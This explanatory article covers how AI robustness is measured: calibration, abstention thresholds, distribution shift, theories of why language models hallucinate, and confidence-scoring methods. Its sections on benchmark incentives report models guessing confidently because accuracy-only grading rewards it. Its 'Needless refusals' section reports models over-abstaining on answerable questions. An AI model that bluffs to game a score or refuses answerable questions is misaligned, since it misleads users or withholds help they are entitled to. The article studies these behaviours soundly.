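# Avoiding confidently wrong answers: how the robustness of AI systems is measured and improved

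## What confident errors and lucky answers are

The OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, part of a set of intergovernmental principles for AI, defines robustness as the ability to withstand or overcome adverse conditions. For systems that classify things or answer questions, a more specific view is that the system should be right for reasons that will still hold next time, and should express doubt or decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. A confident error is a wrong answer given with high stated or implied confidence, so the user has no warning. A lucky answer is a correct answer that came from a guess or a faulty basis and would fail if the question or the conditions changed slightly. Ordinary variation and faults can produce both, even without a deliberate attack.

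On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787-8 crashed shortly after take-off from Ahmedabad. According to NDTV's *How Is Airbus Not Suing Google?* (2025), a Reddit user then searched Google for "last airbus fatal crash". The AI Overview, a summary that a language model writes above the search results, gave the most recent fatal Airbus crash as one that Thursday in India. The headline of the AI Incident Database's *Report 5309* (2025) uses the verb "hallucinates". A hallucination is a plausible false statement produced by a language model, though each benchmark counts hallucinations in its own way.

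Suppose that many people ask search assistants who built the aircraft. The results fall into four groups.

| Result | Example | Accuracy counts it as |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a sound basis | The assistant takes the aircraft type from news reports and answers "Boeing", however the user words the query | Right |
| Right by luck | The assistant repeats whichever manufacturer the query names, and this query happens to name Boeing | Right |
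| Wrong with a warning | The assistant answers "Airbus" and adds that it found conflicting reports | Wrong |
| Wrong with confidence | The assistant answers "Airbus", flatly | Wrong |

(The assistant that parrots the query is an invention for the example, not a diagnosis of Google's system.)

Accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, doesn't distinguish sound answers from lucky ones, or flagged errors from unflagged ones. Two assistants can therefore have the same accuracy even when one is clearly better. Suppose each answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly. The first gives 78 sound answers and 2 lucky ones, and warns its users about 17 of its 20 errors. The second gives 50 sound answers and 30 lucky ones, and warns its users about only 2 of its 20 errors.

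Google tells its users that "AI responses may include mistakes", but BGR's *Google AI Overviews Strike Again Following The Fatal Air India Crash* objected that many people never read the notice. A deeper problem is that the same notice would appear beside a correct answer, so it can't help anyone tell which answers to check.

The four groups are a simplification. A correct answer can also come with needless doubt. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) describes a case in which the model DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the right option in a question about how to make oneself sneeze, but hedged so much ("not completely confident") that a method which estimates confidence from wording gave the answer a low score. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) covers such cases with a different table, which sorts answers by whether they are right and whether the model emitted an uncertainty marker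 while reasoning. A wrong answer without the marker is a "silent failure". That table has no category for lucky answers, as one of the paper's own examples shows. Asked which element discovered in 1782 has the symbol Te, the model correctly answered tellurium, with no marker, and the paper classifies this as the desired case. But the model's reasoning also said the element was discovered in copper ore from the Ural Mountains, when it was actually gold ore from Transylvania. The answer probably didn't depend on that detail, but a table of right and wrong answers would look the same if it had.

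Testers have to change the question and ask again to see whether an answer depends on something it shouldn't. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) does this for wrong answers. It calls an error a "semantic illusion" if some variant of the question produces the right answer, and a "confabulation" if no variant does and the model expresses no doubt on any of them. The labels depend on which variants the tester tried, since one more rewording can turn a confabulation into an illusion. Whether a right answer counts as "lucky" or "sound" also depends on the variants tried, because an answer that stays right through ten rewordings may fail on the eleventh.

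### Confidence, and declining to answer

A confidence score is a number attached to an answer, meant to show how likely the answer is to be correct. Its quality has two aspects, and a score can be good in one but bad in the other.

A system is well calibrated when its confidence matches its results, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models from several laboratories to rate their confidence in their own answers from 0 to 100. OpenAI's models were overconfident, with an average stated confidence of about 98 and about 82% of their answers correct. Part of such a gap can come from how answers are marked. When the study provisionally re-scored the answers, it counted fewer as wrong, and about half of those had a stated confidence above 80. The exact share depended on the scoring, but there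 were a substantial number of high-confidence errors in every version the study computed.

Discrimination is how well confidence scores rank correct answers above wrong ones. A system that is right 80% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 80% is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so its scores don't help anyone decide which answers to check. A system that gives 99% to every correct answer and 95% to every wrong one has perfect discrimination, even though it is badly overconfident about its errors.

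Discrimination matters because it lets a system answer selectively. Abstention means declining to answer, saying "I don't know", or passing the case to someone else. The answer threshold is the confidence level below which the system abstains. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those. Suppose a system would get 20 of 100 cases wrong if it answered them all. If the threshold withholds its 30 least confident answers, and 15 of those are wrong, the system makes 5 errors in the 70 cases it answers. Coverage is 70%, and selective risk falls from 20% to about 7%. The system also withholds 15 correct answers, so whether the threshold is worth using depends on how much harm errors and abstentions do.

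### How conditions change

Each of these figures comes from a set of test cases. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. It has three main kinds.

Sometimes the inputs change while the right answer for each input stays the same. For example, a bird classifier trained on photographs of gulls over water might be tested on photographs of gulls in a zoo. If it relied on the water to identify gulls, it is likely to misidentify them. The water is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but does not make the answer correct.

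Sometimes the share of cases with each correct answer changes. For example, a test might detect 90% of ill patients and wrongly flag 5% of healthy ones. At a clinic where 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, it flags 90 ill and 45 healthy people, so about 67% of its positive results are right. At a clinic where only 10 of 1,000 are ill, it flags 9 ill and about 50 healthy people, so about 15% are right. The test and the signs of illness are the same at both clinics, but 67% confidence in a positive result is accurate at the first and too high at the second, where it leads to confident errors.

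Sometimes the correct answer to the same input changes over time. Loss of smell was a strong sign of Covid-19 in 2020 but a weaker one with the variants of 2022, so the same symptoms came to support a different conclusion. The answer to the question of which airliner crashed most recently changed on 12 June 2025, and a model trained before that date could not have learned the new answer.

An edge case is a rare or extreme input that seldom or never appears in ordinary test data. It can occur even when the overall mix of inputs hasn't changed, as when a self-driving car encounters someone riding a self-balancing single-wheeled board.

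### Stability, reasons and their limits

*Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) quotes a definition from the philosophers Freiesleben and Grote that is meant to cover all of this. They define robustness as the "relative stability" of a chosen target under chosen changes to something else. Anyone who uses the definition has to specify the target (usually performance in use), what changes, how far it changes, and how much loss is tolerable. This makes claims about robustness clearer, because "this model is robust" means very little until those details are specified.

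On the wording alone, a system that is stably wrong seems to count as robust. For example, a program that answers "C" to every multiple-choice question gives perfectly stable answers. Real models show milder versions of this. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) had several people run the same models on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and measured confidence by how often repeated runs agreed. For GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, 28% of the distinct cases were confidently wrong for every person who ran them. Some of that is an artefact, because a few questions look ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, and the model avoided option D whatever it contained. Still, some errors recurred, with full agreement, across different people and prompts.

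Freiesleben and Grote respond that the analysis only makes sense for a model that already performs well under its original conditions. This excludes the program that always answers "C", but it doesn't obviously exclude a model that is right on 95% of cases and wrong on the other 5% in the same way every time. Dietterich's *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence* instead makes success part of the definition, so that a robust system is one that "remains safe and successful" despite faulty models, failed sensors, human mistakes and changes in the world.

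Vandenburgh (2023) argues in *Machine Learning and Knowledge* that users should trust an algorithm only if they are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. Success alone is not enough, because a belief that is true by luck is not knowledge. He uses an example from Bertrand Russell, in which someone looks at a stopped clock that shows 8:14 when it happens to be 8:14. The person's belief is true and they had decent grounds for it, but a minute later they would have been wrong. Philosophers call a belief "safe" if it could not easily have been wrong, meaning that it is also true in similar situations where the person would still hold it.

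Vandenburgh gives the example of a Covid-19 detector for chest x-rays, studied by DeGrave and colleagues. The positive and negative training images came from different collections, and the detector used differences between the collections, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. When the researchers paired healthy lungs with backgrounds from Covid patients' x-rays, performance fell. So when the detector gives a correct diagnosis, it may be correct only by luck.

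A model can be safe even if an irrelevant feature influences it, as long as that feature can never make its answer wrong. Vandenburgh gives the example of a toy model that must report whether x is 0 or 1. It computes x + 0.3xy, where y is an unrelated 0 or 1, and reports 1 if the result exceeds 0.5. An explanation tool could reasonably flag y as an influence, but the model's answer is right for all four combinations of x and y.

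All this depends heavily on "similar situations", and Vandenburgh concedes that nobody has a good measure of similarity. If a patient moves a few centimetres, almost every pixel in the image changes, though the situation hardly does. Hornischer shows that a problem remains even if we have a measure. Suppose that whenever a classifier of handwritten digits answers "2" for an image, it must also answer "2" for every image within some fixed distance. Now suppose we morph a 2 into a 7 through realistic images, in steps smaller than that distance. The classifier answers "2" for the first image, so it must answer "2" for the next, and so on until it answers "2" for the 7. If every realistic image connects to every other in this way, the classifier must answer "2" for all of them or none.

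His general theorem drops the assumption about morphing and uses four principles, each of which looks harmless:

- A behaviour that a model shows robustly is one that it does show.
- Trustworthy behaviour is robust.
- If a trustworthy behaviour is absent on some input, then there is an input on which it is robustly absent.
- If a behaviour is trustworthy, then so is the claim that no slight change can trick the model into it.

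Together, the principles imply that trustworthy behaviour can have no boundary where similar inputs get different treatment. There are two ways to avoid this, and both give up the third principle. The first lets the required distance shrink for inputs closer to the boundary, but then typical neural networks meet the requirement however badly they are trained. Hornischer considers the second, a probabilistic version, more promising. It requires the behaviour to hold for most nearby inputs, with closer ones given more weight.

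If a classifier can give two different answers, there may well be inputs where a tiny change flips one into the other, and training cannot make every answer stable by a fixed margin. Allowing the classifier to abstain doesn't remove the boundary, but it can put a band of declined cases between "2" and "7", so that a small change turns an answer into a refusal instead of a different answer.

Such a band only helps with confusions the designer anticipated. Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, separates known unknowns, the uncertain aspects of the world that a system models explicitly, from unknown unknowns, which its models leave out. He argues that models will always leave some things out, because nobody can list every precondition of an action (a car won't start with a potato in the tailpipe) and because a model that included everything would need an impossible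 amount of training data. Confidence scores mostly reflect known unknowns. A classifier trained on 54 kinds of insect can only divide its confidence among those 54 names, and all of them are wrong if the insect is a 55th kind. In the talk *Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Dietterich therefore puts an anomaly detector in front of the classifier to reject inputs that differ too much from the training examples.

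### Whether a high success rate is enough

One objection to most of this is that if a detector is right 95% of the time, a patient has no reason to care whether it relies on the space above people's shoulders. Reliabilism, a respected position in philosophy, supports this objection. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On that view, odd features matter only if they lower the success rate.

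Critics reply that a success rate holds only for the conditions in which it was measured, and those conditions may make the system look better than it is. As Vandenburgh points out, if 2% of patients have a disease, a model that hardly ever reports the disease will be right nearly all the time, even if its outputs are unrelated to who has it. Defenders of reliabilism about algorithms accept much of this. They want reliability in actual use, and may ask for a record of successful deployment or evidence of robustness before they call a system reliable.

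The remaining dispute is about shortcuts that keep working. A classifier that identifies gulls by the water behind them could be right for years, but Vandenburgh would still deny that its users know they are looking at gulls. If the builder can guarantee the conditions the shortcut depends on, for example with a fixed camera on one stretch of coast, the reliabilist's view seems more useful in practice. Most builders can't, and for them the best clue to how the success rate will change is what the classifier bases its answers on.

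The 54 kinds of insect come from a real project, which Dietterich (2024) describes in *AI in Open Worlds*. Entomologists collected 100 specimens of each kind in order to judge the health of streams from the insects living in them, and the resulting classifier reached about 90% accuracy. But the United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and a net dragged through a stream also brings up leaves and trash. In 2011 the team estimated how well the system could tell unfamiliar kinds from the 54 it was trained on. If it were set to make both kinds of error at the same rate, it would reject a fifth of the familiar insects and accept a fifth of the unfamiliar ones. Dietterich concluded that the classifier was not usable until someone solved this problem.

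## Setting the cost of a wrong answer and of a refusal

Rejecting a familiar insect and accepting an unfamiliar one needn't be equally harmful. A rejected specimen takes up an entomologist's time, but a false identification may go unnoticed and distort the assessment of a whole stream. Whoever sets an answer threshold has to weigh these harms against each other. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces the standard rule for doing so to a 1970 paper by Chow.

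### The answer rule

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. An answer with probability p of being correct then earns p − (1 − p)L on average. Answering scores better than abstaining when this average is above 0, which happens when p is greater than L/(1 + L). This break-even probability is the answer threshold, t. The penalty that sets a given threshold t is L = t/(1 − t).

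| Answer threshold t | Penalty for an error | Average score at p = 60% | At p = 80% | At p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth giving when the penalty for an error is 1 or 3 points, but not when it is 9.

Real costs are rarely measured in points, but the confidence threshold t can be calculated in any unit. If a right answer is worth R, a wrong one W and an abstention A, then t = (A − W)/(R − W). Suppose that a correct automatic identification costs the stream survey nothing, a wrong one costs $20 in repeated fieldwork, and an entomologist charges $2 to identify a specimen. Then t = (−2 + 20)/(0 + 20) = 0.9, and the classifier should leave any insect it is less than 90% sure of to the entomologist. If the entomologist charged $10, t would fall to 0.5,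 and at $20 or more the classifier should never abstain.

The rule assumes that p is accurate. If t is 0.9 and a system reports 95% confidence in answers that are right only 80% of the time, it will give those answers. At 95% accuracy it would gain an average of half a point per answer, but at 80% it loses an average of one point. The rule also treats every error as equally bad, which is often false.

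### Why pretraining produces errors

A penalty of 0 gives a threshold of 0, so the system should always answer. Accuracy works this way because it scores abstentions and errors alike as zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of grading is one of two reasons language models give confident wrong answers. The other is pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. They show mathematically that a model can learn to produce falsehoods during pretraining even if every sentence in the text is true.

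Their proof links writing to the task of sorting valid statements from invalid ones. A language model gives every possible statement some probability, so anyone can use it to sort statements by calling those above a cut-off probability valid. The proof shows that a model that sorts badly must also write falsehoods.

To make this exact, take a finite set of plausible statements, of which v are valid and e are errors. Build a test in which half the statements come from the training text, all of them valid, and the other half are errors picked at random. Set the cut-off at 1/e. Let M be the share of the test that the model sorts wrongly, and let G be the probability that it produces an error when it writes. Then:

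G ≥ 2M − v/e − δ

For the statements above the cut-off, the last term, δ, is the absolute difference between their share of the training text and the total probability the model gives them.

The proof deals separately with the two ways to sort a statement wrongly. The first is to put an error above the cut-off. Each such error makes up 1/(2e) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/e, so it adds at least twice as much to G as to M. The second is to put a valid statement below the cut-off. Suppose such statements make up a tenth of the training text, and therefore a twentieth of the test. If δ is small, the model also puts about a tenth of its probability below the cut-off. The valid statements there can account for only a little of it, at most 1/e each and v/e in total, so the rest must go to errors.

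A question about someone's birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If a model misclassifies 20% of such statements and δ is 0.01, at least 38% of its responses will be errors.

The bound is useful only if wrong responses greatly outnumber valid ones, because otherwise v/e outweighs the rest of the bound. δ must also be small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it so. If δ were not zero, scaling all the probabilities above the cut-off up or down by a single factor would fit the training text better, and pretraining adjusts the model to improve that fit. The researchers call δ a measure of miscalibration, but it concerns the probabilities of pieces of text, not the confidence that a user sees.

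Later training can make δ large, and then the bound no longer implies errors. So the theorem doesn't mean that finished products must hallucinate. A program that uses a list of known answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, never makes an error, though it imitates human writing very poorly.

### Facts that appear once

Some facts follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so a model that didn't see the date in training has to guess. For such facts, the theory sets a lower bound on errors that depends on how many training examples state a fact that appears only once.

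The number of facts that appear only once in the training text can be used to estimate how often a model will be asked about facts that don't appear there at all. The method comes from Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher logs 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear in the log only once. Turing's method estimates a chance of about 20% that the next bird will be a species new to the log. In the same way, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, about 20% of the birthdays that people ask about will be new to the model. Kalai and colleagues conclude that the model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong after pretraining. Capital cities appear many times, so this argument gives no reason to expect errors about them, and models rarely get them wrong.

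The exact theorem is weaker than "at least 20%". Its lower bound is the share of facts seen once minus δ, 2/e and a sample-size term, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. This bound holds with 99% probability. With a million examples, the sample-size term is about 12 percentage points, so the guaranteed minimum for birthdays is about 8%, even if δ is zero. With 100 million examples, that minimum rises to about 18%. The theorem also assumes that each right answer is random and independent of the others, and that it can be written in only one way.

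Other errors have other causes. Language models are known to invent references, even though a published article usually appears in many places, from journal lists to its author's web page. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles. Models also miscount letters. Asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 every time. Models read text in chunks of several letters, which makes single letters hard to count. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got the right answer by spelling the word out first.

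### What accuracy rewards

After pretraining, developers train a model further and try to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests undermine this effort. When a test scores only accuracy, a guess at someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess might be right, however unsure the model is.

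"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten influential benchmarks from popular leaderboards. Nine, including the science questions of GPQA and the programming tasks of SWE-bench, mark each response as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade responses from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" may score lower than a response rated fair despite containing falsehoods. Some other benchmarks penalise errors, but developers and leaderboards usually give accuracy more prominence.

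OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post for general readers, has a good example of the effect. It compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. Here are their scores per 100 questions at different penalties:

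| Penalty for an error | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Refusing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| 3 | −56 | −201 | 0 |
| 9 | −212 | −651 | 0 |

The older model, o4-mini, answered 51 more questions per 100 than the newer one, getting 2 more right and 49 more wrong. It therefore scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.04 points.

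But the newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, isn't good on these questions either. When it answers, it is right 46% of the time, so a user who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one would do slightly better with a program that always refuses. If a wrong answer loses the user only half as much as a right one gains, gpt-5-thinking-mini is better than always refusing (9 points), but o4-mini is still worse (about −14).

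Arithmetic shows that scoring by accuracy rewards guessing. It is harder to establish that this reward is a large part of why hallucinations persist. The survey of benchmarks identifies the incentive but doesn't measure how strongly developers respond to it. Developers can resist it, as OpenAI itself did when it released a model that scored lower on accuracy than its predecessor because it abstained so often.

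### Do models obey a stated threshold?

The penalties in the table were applied after the models had answered, so they could not have affected the answers. A model that guesses when wrong answers carry no penalty might refuse more often when the penalty is large. Kalai and colleagues therefore want benchmarks to state the scoring rule with each question. They argue that without a stated rule no single model can be best for everyone, because users disagree about when a refusal is sensible. With a stated rule, one model could in principle be best at every threshold. They also want the rule in the main benchmarks, since an extra test for hallucination has little effect when many other tests reward guessing.

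They have used two wordings. In the 2025 version, the model is told to answer only if its confidence is above t. A correct answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. (The penalty for t = 0.75 is printed as 2, but the formula gives 3.) In the 2026 version, the model is told to abstain if its probability of being correct is below, say, 75%, and that "Abstention is scored at 75% correct." A correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0.75 and an error 0. The general formula from earlier gives a threshold of (0.75 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 0.75, the same as in the 2025 version with t = 0.75.

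Kalai and colleagues tried the second wording on four leading models of 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model received all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first with no rule and then with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Stating the rule helped. For example, when the experimenters deducted 1 point per error without telling the model, GPT-5 scored 5 points per 100 questions, but it scored 18 when the prompt stated the matching threshold of 0.5. Grok 4 went from 2 to 22, while Gemini 3 Pro gained only 3 points. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At 0.75 and 0.9, each would have scored higher by refusing every question.

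The same experiment supports the point about incentives. The researchers added a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. With no rule stated, the safeguard lowered the accuracy of all four models (GPT-5 fell from 49% to 42%), so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised all four models' scores (GPT-5's rose from 18 to 30). The safeguard also improved scores at a penalty of 0, but that comparison isn't exactly equivalent, because there the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

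A higher abstention rate doesn't prove that a model is following the threshold. The prompt may simply have reminded it that abstaining is possible. Moon separated these explanations, using smaller models with public weights. The main tests covered four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3), each at three stages of its later training, which makes 12 versions. On 500 short factual questions, Moon used the 2026 rule word for word, with and without one extra line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." These were the average abstention rates:

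| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line had a very large effect on how often the models abstained, and the threshold had almost none. Without the line, a stricter threshold even made them abstain slightly less. Other changes of wording also affected abstention. At t = 0.75, the models abstained 35% of the time with one paraphrase of the rule and 10% with another. They abstained 55% of the time with a line that gave no threshold and merely allowed "I don't know".

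Moon also looked for inconsistent decisions. A model that declines a question when 50% confidence is enough shouldn't answer it when 90% is required. Across five thresholds and 1,000 questions, the 12 versions were inconsistent in this way on 13.5% of questions on average, and the worst was on 40%. This isn't conclusive for any single question, since the stated threshold might itself change how confident the model is. But a user who raises t expects fewer risky answers, whatever the cause of the inconsistency.

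A model might ignore the threshold only because it can't estimate how likely it is to be right, so Moon ran another test that supplied the probability. Each prompt included the model's own answer, a stated probability that it was correct (such as 70%), and the rule, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), the 12 versions averaged 0.04. This may be partly because the Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 versions gave their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the supplied probability. When Moon removed the question and answer and left just the numbers, the average rose to only 0.18.

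These results don't carry over directly to the largest models. The four leading models abstained more as t rose. When Moon tested the final versions of the small models on questions from a checked edition of SimpleQA, none clearly abstained more at 0.9 than at 0.75, so size may well matter. But a model can respond to a threshold and still apply it badly. According to Moon, Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the stated threshold was only 10%. A builder who puts a threshold in a prompt should at least run the same questions at several values of t and check that coverage falls as t rises. The builder can instead apply the threshold outside the model, to a confidence score. This guarantees that coverage never rises with t, but it doesn't guarantee a good choice of answers.

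### Needless refusals

The obvious objection to penalties is that they teach or tell a system to refuse questions it could have answered. Moon's extra line did exactly this. At t = 0.5, the small models answered only 7% of questions, and 82% of those answers were right. A threshold outside the model, applied to a corrected confidence score, answered 46% with 71% right. On the penalty scale that is a difference of about 13 points per 100 questions. (Moon corrected the scores using results from the same questions, which flatters the second method.)

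In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured needless refusal directly by making models guess after they abstained, to see whether the withheld answers would have been right. Their prompt asks the model for its confidence, adds five principles such as "Always tell the truth", and states payoffs of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining. These payoffs imply a confidence threshold of (0.4 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.7, which the prompt doesn't state.

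They compared this with a plain instruction to reply "I don't know" when uncertain, using PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure facts. Under the plain instruction, the small open model Llama-3-8B answered 0.2% of the questions, too few to be useful.

| Prompt for GPT-5 mini | Coverage | Selective risk | Share of would-be errors withheld | Share of would-be correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
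| No special instruction | 97% | 53% | 5% | 1% |
| "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 88% | 53% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 64% | 19% |

Zong and colleagues say the plain instruction causes severe over-abstention, and it did lead GPT-5 mini to withhold more than half of the answers it would have got right. But under I-CALM's own payoffs, the plain instruction did better, scoring about 45 points per 100 questions against about 34 for I-CALM. Refusing every question would have scored 40. I-CALM's answers were right about 64% of the time, below the 70% at which answering scores as much as refusing.

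At a threshold of 0.5, with no points for abstaining and 1 point lost per error, the two prompts score almost exactly the same, about 16 points per 100 questions. With a smaller penalty for errors, I-CALM is the better choice. The number of correct answers a system withholds is therefore not enough to judge whether it refuses too much, because that depends on the penalty for errors.

I-CALM's prompt can still be better at picking which answers to withhold. Zong and colleagues score this as the share of errors withheld minus the share of correct answers withheld. Averaged over three models, I-CALM beat the best alternative at the same coverage by 28.7%. But for GPT-5 mini, it scored slightly lower than ranking answers by the model's stated confidence (0.44 against 0.48).

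### Whose costs?

Kalai and colleagues accept the objection that no single threshold t suits everyone. They say the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but this is impractical because harm depends on the question, the application and the user. They argue that a benchmark can still use somewhat arbitrary thresholds if it states them, because it then tests whether a model can adapt. Moon's results suggest that such a benchmark should report how a model's decisions change with the threshold and which questions it answers, as well as how often it abstains.

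They also concede that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. A model could do very well on a benchmark with stated rules and still have to estimate how much an error would harm the person using it. The company that deploys the model can partly solve this by putting a rule in the model's standing instructions, if the company knows how much errors harm its users and the model follows the rule.

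A simpler way to compare models doesn't require agreement on the threshold t. The developer publishes the shares of correct, wrong and withheld answers, as OpenAI did for SimpleQA, and readers apply their own penalties. They can't do this with a single accuracy figure, because it combines errors with abstentions. The three shares describe the model only under the prompt that produced them, so a reader who plans to state a threshold in the prompt also needs the shares at that threshold.

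Even a single user may need different penalties for different errors. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, overestimating an elevator's capacity is worse than making a mistake that misleads a student. Underestimating the capacity may only mean a few extra trips. For such a question, the system needs a higher confidence threshold for large numbers than for small ones, or it should give the lower figure when it is unsure.

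## Obtaining a confidence score from a model

The answer rule requires a confidence score p for each answer. Builders can get one from the model's own calculations, from a confidence estimate in its output, from repeated answers, or from another model. These sources differ in how much computation they use, what access they require, and which errors they miss.

Researchers usually compare confidence scores by AUROC, a measure of discrimination. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one.

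### Class and token probabilities

A classifier computes a raw score for each class and converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The highest probability is the simplest confidence score, and it requires no extra computation.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, but longer answers tend to get lower probabilities. If every token has a probability of 90%, a 5-token answer gets 59% and a 20-token answer gets 12%. Averaging over the tokens removes most of this effect, but can hide a low probability for the one token that matters, such as the year in a long sentence about a battle. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a comparison of 12 models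 that handle images as well as text, found that the most uncertain token was a better guide than the average.

Token probabilities also mix doubt about wording with doubt about facts. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" split the probability between them, so the probability of each understates the model's confidence in the answer. The P(True) method avoids this by prompting the model to judge whether its answer is true and using the probability of the token "True" as the score.

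These methods require token probabilities, which not every provider reveals. *Absurd World* (2026) used models from OpenAI and Google for its entropy analysis because those companies supply the probabilities.

Even when token probabilities are available, high ones don't always indicate a correct answer. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found that an "I don't know" learned in training looks as certain as a correct fact, and that on questions about citations, wrong answers tended to look more certain than correct ones. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) suggest one reason in *From Loops to Oops*: a model may be uncertain internally, but once it has started to invent an answer, the tokens that continue it can get high probabilities.

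### Confidence that the model states

The easiest method is to ask the model how confident it is. This works with any language model and adds only a few tokens. The model can reply with a number or in words, but words need to be converted into a number, for example by a rule that turns "I am not very sure" into 0.3.

Many models give nearly the same confidence score every time. In the comparison of 12 multimodal models, about 81% of the readable scores were the maximum, whether the answer was right or wrong. Almost 10% of the responses contained no readable score, and using larger models didn't fix either problem.

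The prompt makes a big difference. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested 24 methods that need only a model's text output, using GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two sizes of Qwen3. One prompt asks for several candidate answers plus "None of the above", with a probability for each, and requires the probabilities to add up to 100%. For example, a model asked who built the aircraft in the Ahmedabad crash might give Boeing 70%, Airbus 15%, Embraer 5% and "None of the above" 10%.

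Listing candidate answers helped most where confidence was furthest from accuracy. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the small model Qwen3-4B answered about a quarter correctly. When it gave a single number, the gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 64 percentage points. When it listed candidates, the gap fell to 20 points. Wang and Zhang suggest that listing candidates makes the model compare them instead of judging one answer alone.

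### Agreement among repeated answers

If a model gives a different answer each time someone asks the same question, it is probably guessing. Semantic entropy turns this idea into a score. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe the method, which has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks each token. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers.
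2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other, which a second language model can judge.
3. Let p be each group's share of the answers, and compute the entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where the sum runs over the groups.

Suppose that ten answers about the aircraft in the Ahmedabad crash split into seven for Boeing, two for Airbus and one for Embraer. With natural logarithms, which give entropy in units called nats:

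H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

If all ten answers agree, there is one group with p = 1, and H = −1 × ln 1 = 0. If all ten differ, H is ln 10, or about 2.30.

The p in this formula is a group's share of the answers, not the chance that an answer is correct. *HalluScan* (2026) converts H to a score between 0 and 1 by dividing it by its largest possible value, which gives 0.35 for the split above. This doesn't mean a 35% chance of error, so a builder still has to compare such scores with actual results before using them in the answer rule.

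Entropy also scores the question rather than any particular answer, so it would still be 0.80 if the system showed its user the lone "Embraer" answer. A five-five split between two answers has a lower entropy, 0.69, even though each answer has less support than "Boeing" did. To score the displayed answer, a builder can use the share of samples that agree with it, which is 0.7 for Boeing and 0.1 for Embraer. SelfCheckGPT, a related method that compares the displayed answer with the samples, did slightly better than semantic entropy in Wang and Zhang's tests (0.78 against 0.76).

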